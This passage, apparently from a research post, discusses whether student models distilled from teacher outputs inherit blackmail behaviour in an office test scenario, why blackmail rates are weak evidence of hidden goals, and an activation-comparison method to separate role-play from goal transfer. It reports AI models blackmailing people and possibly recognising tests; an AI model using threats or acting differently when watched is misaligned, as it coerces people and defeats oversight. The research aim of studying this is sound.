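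Blackmail rates are also weak evidence about internal objectives. A rate of 26% could come from a student that always weighs the threat against an aim and finds it worthwhile in a quarter of runs, or from one that reproduces a familiar story in a quarter of runs. The two would respond differently if the stakes changed, but repeating a single scenario hundreds of times gives the same figure for both. A low rate is equally ambiguous, because a student with a hidden objective might see no advantage in blackmail or might recognise the scenario as a test.

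The swapping method is unusually well suited to studying what changes inside a student. Two Gemini students could share a pretrained model, every prompt and about 95% of their answers, and differ only in which teacher answered the role-play prompts. Only one of them would blackmail. Researchers could compare their activations on the office scenario, find the difference that causes the blackmail, and add it to the other student. If that student then wrote more dramatic fiction as well as more threats, the difference would probably be a readiness to play a part. If it instead pursued the same outcome by other means when threats were useless, in tasks that looked nothing like a story, that would be the first evidence from a production model that a teacher had passed on something like a goal.
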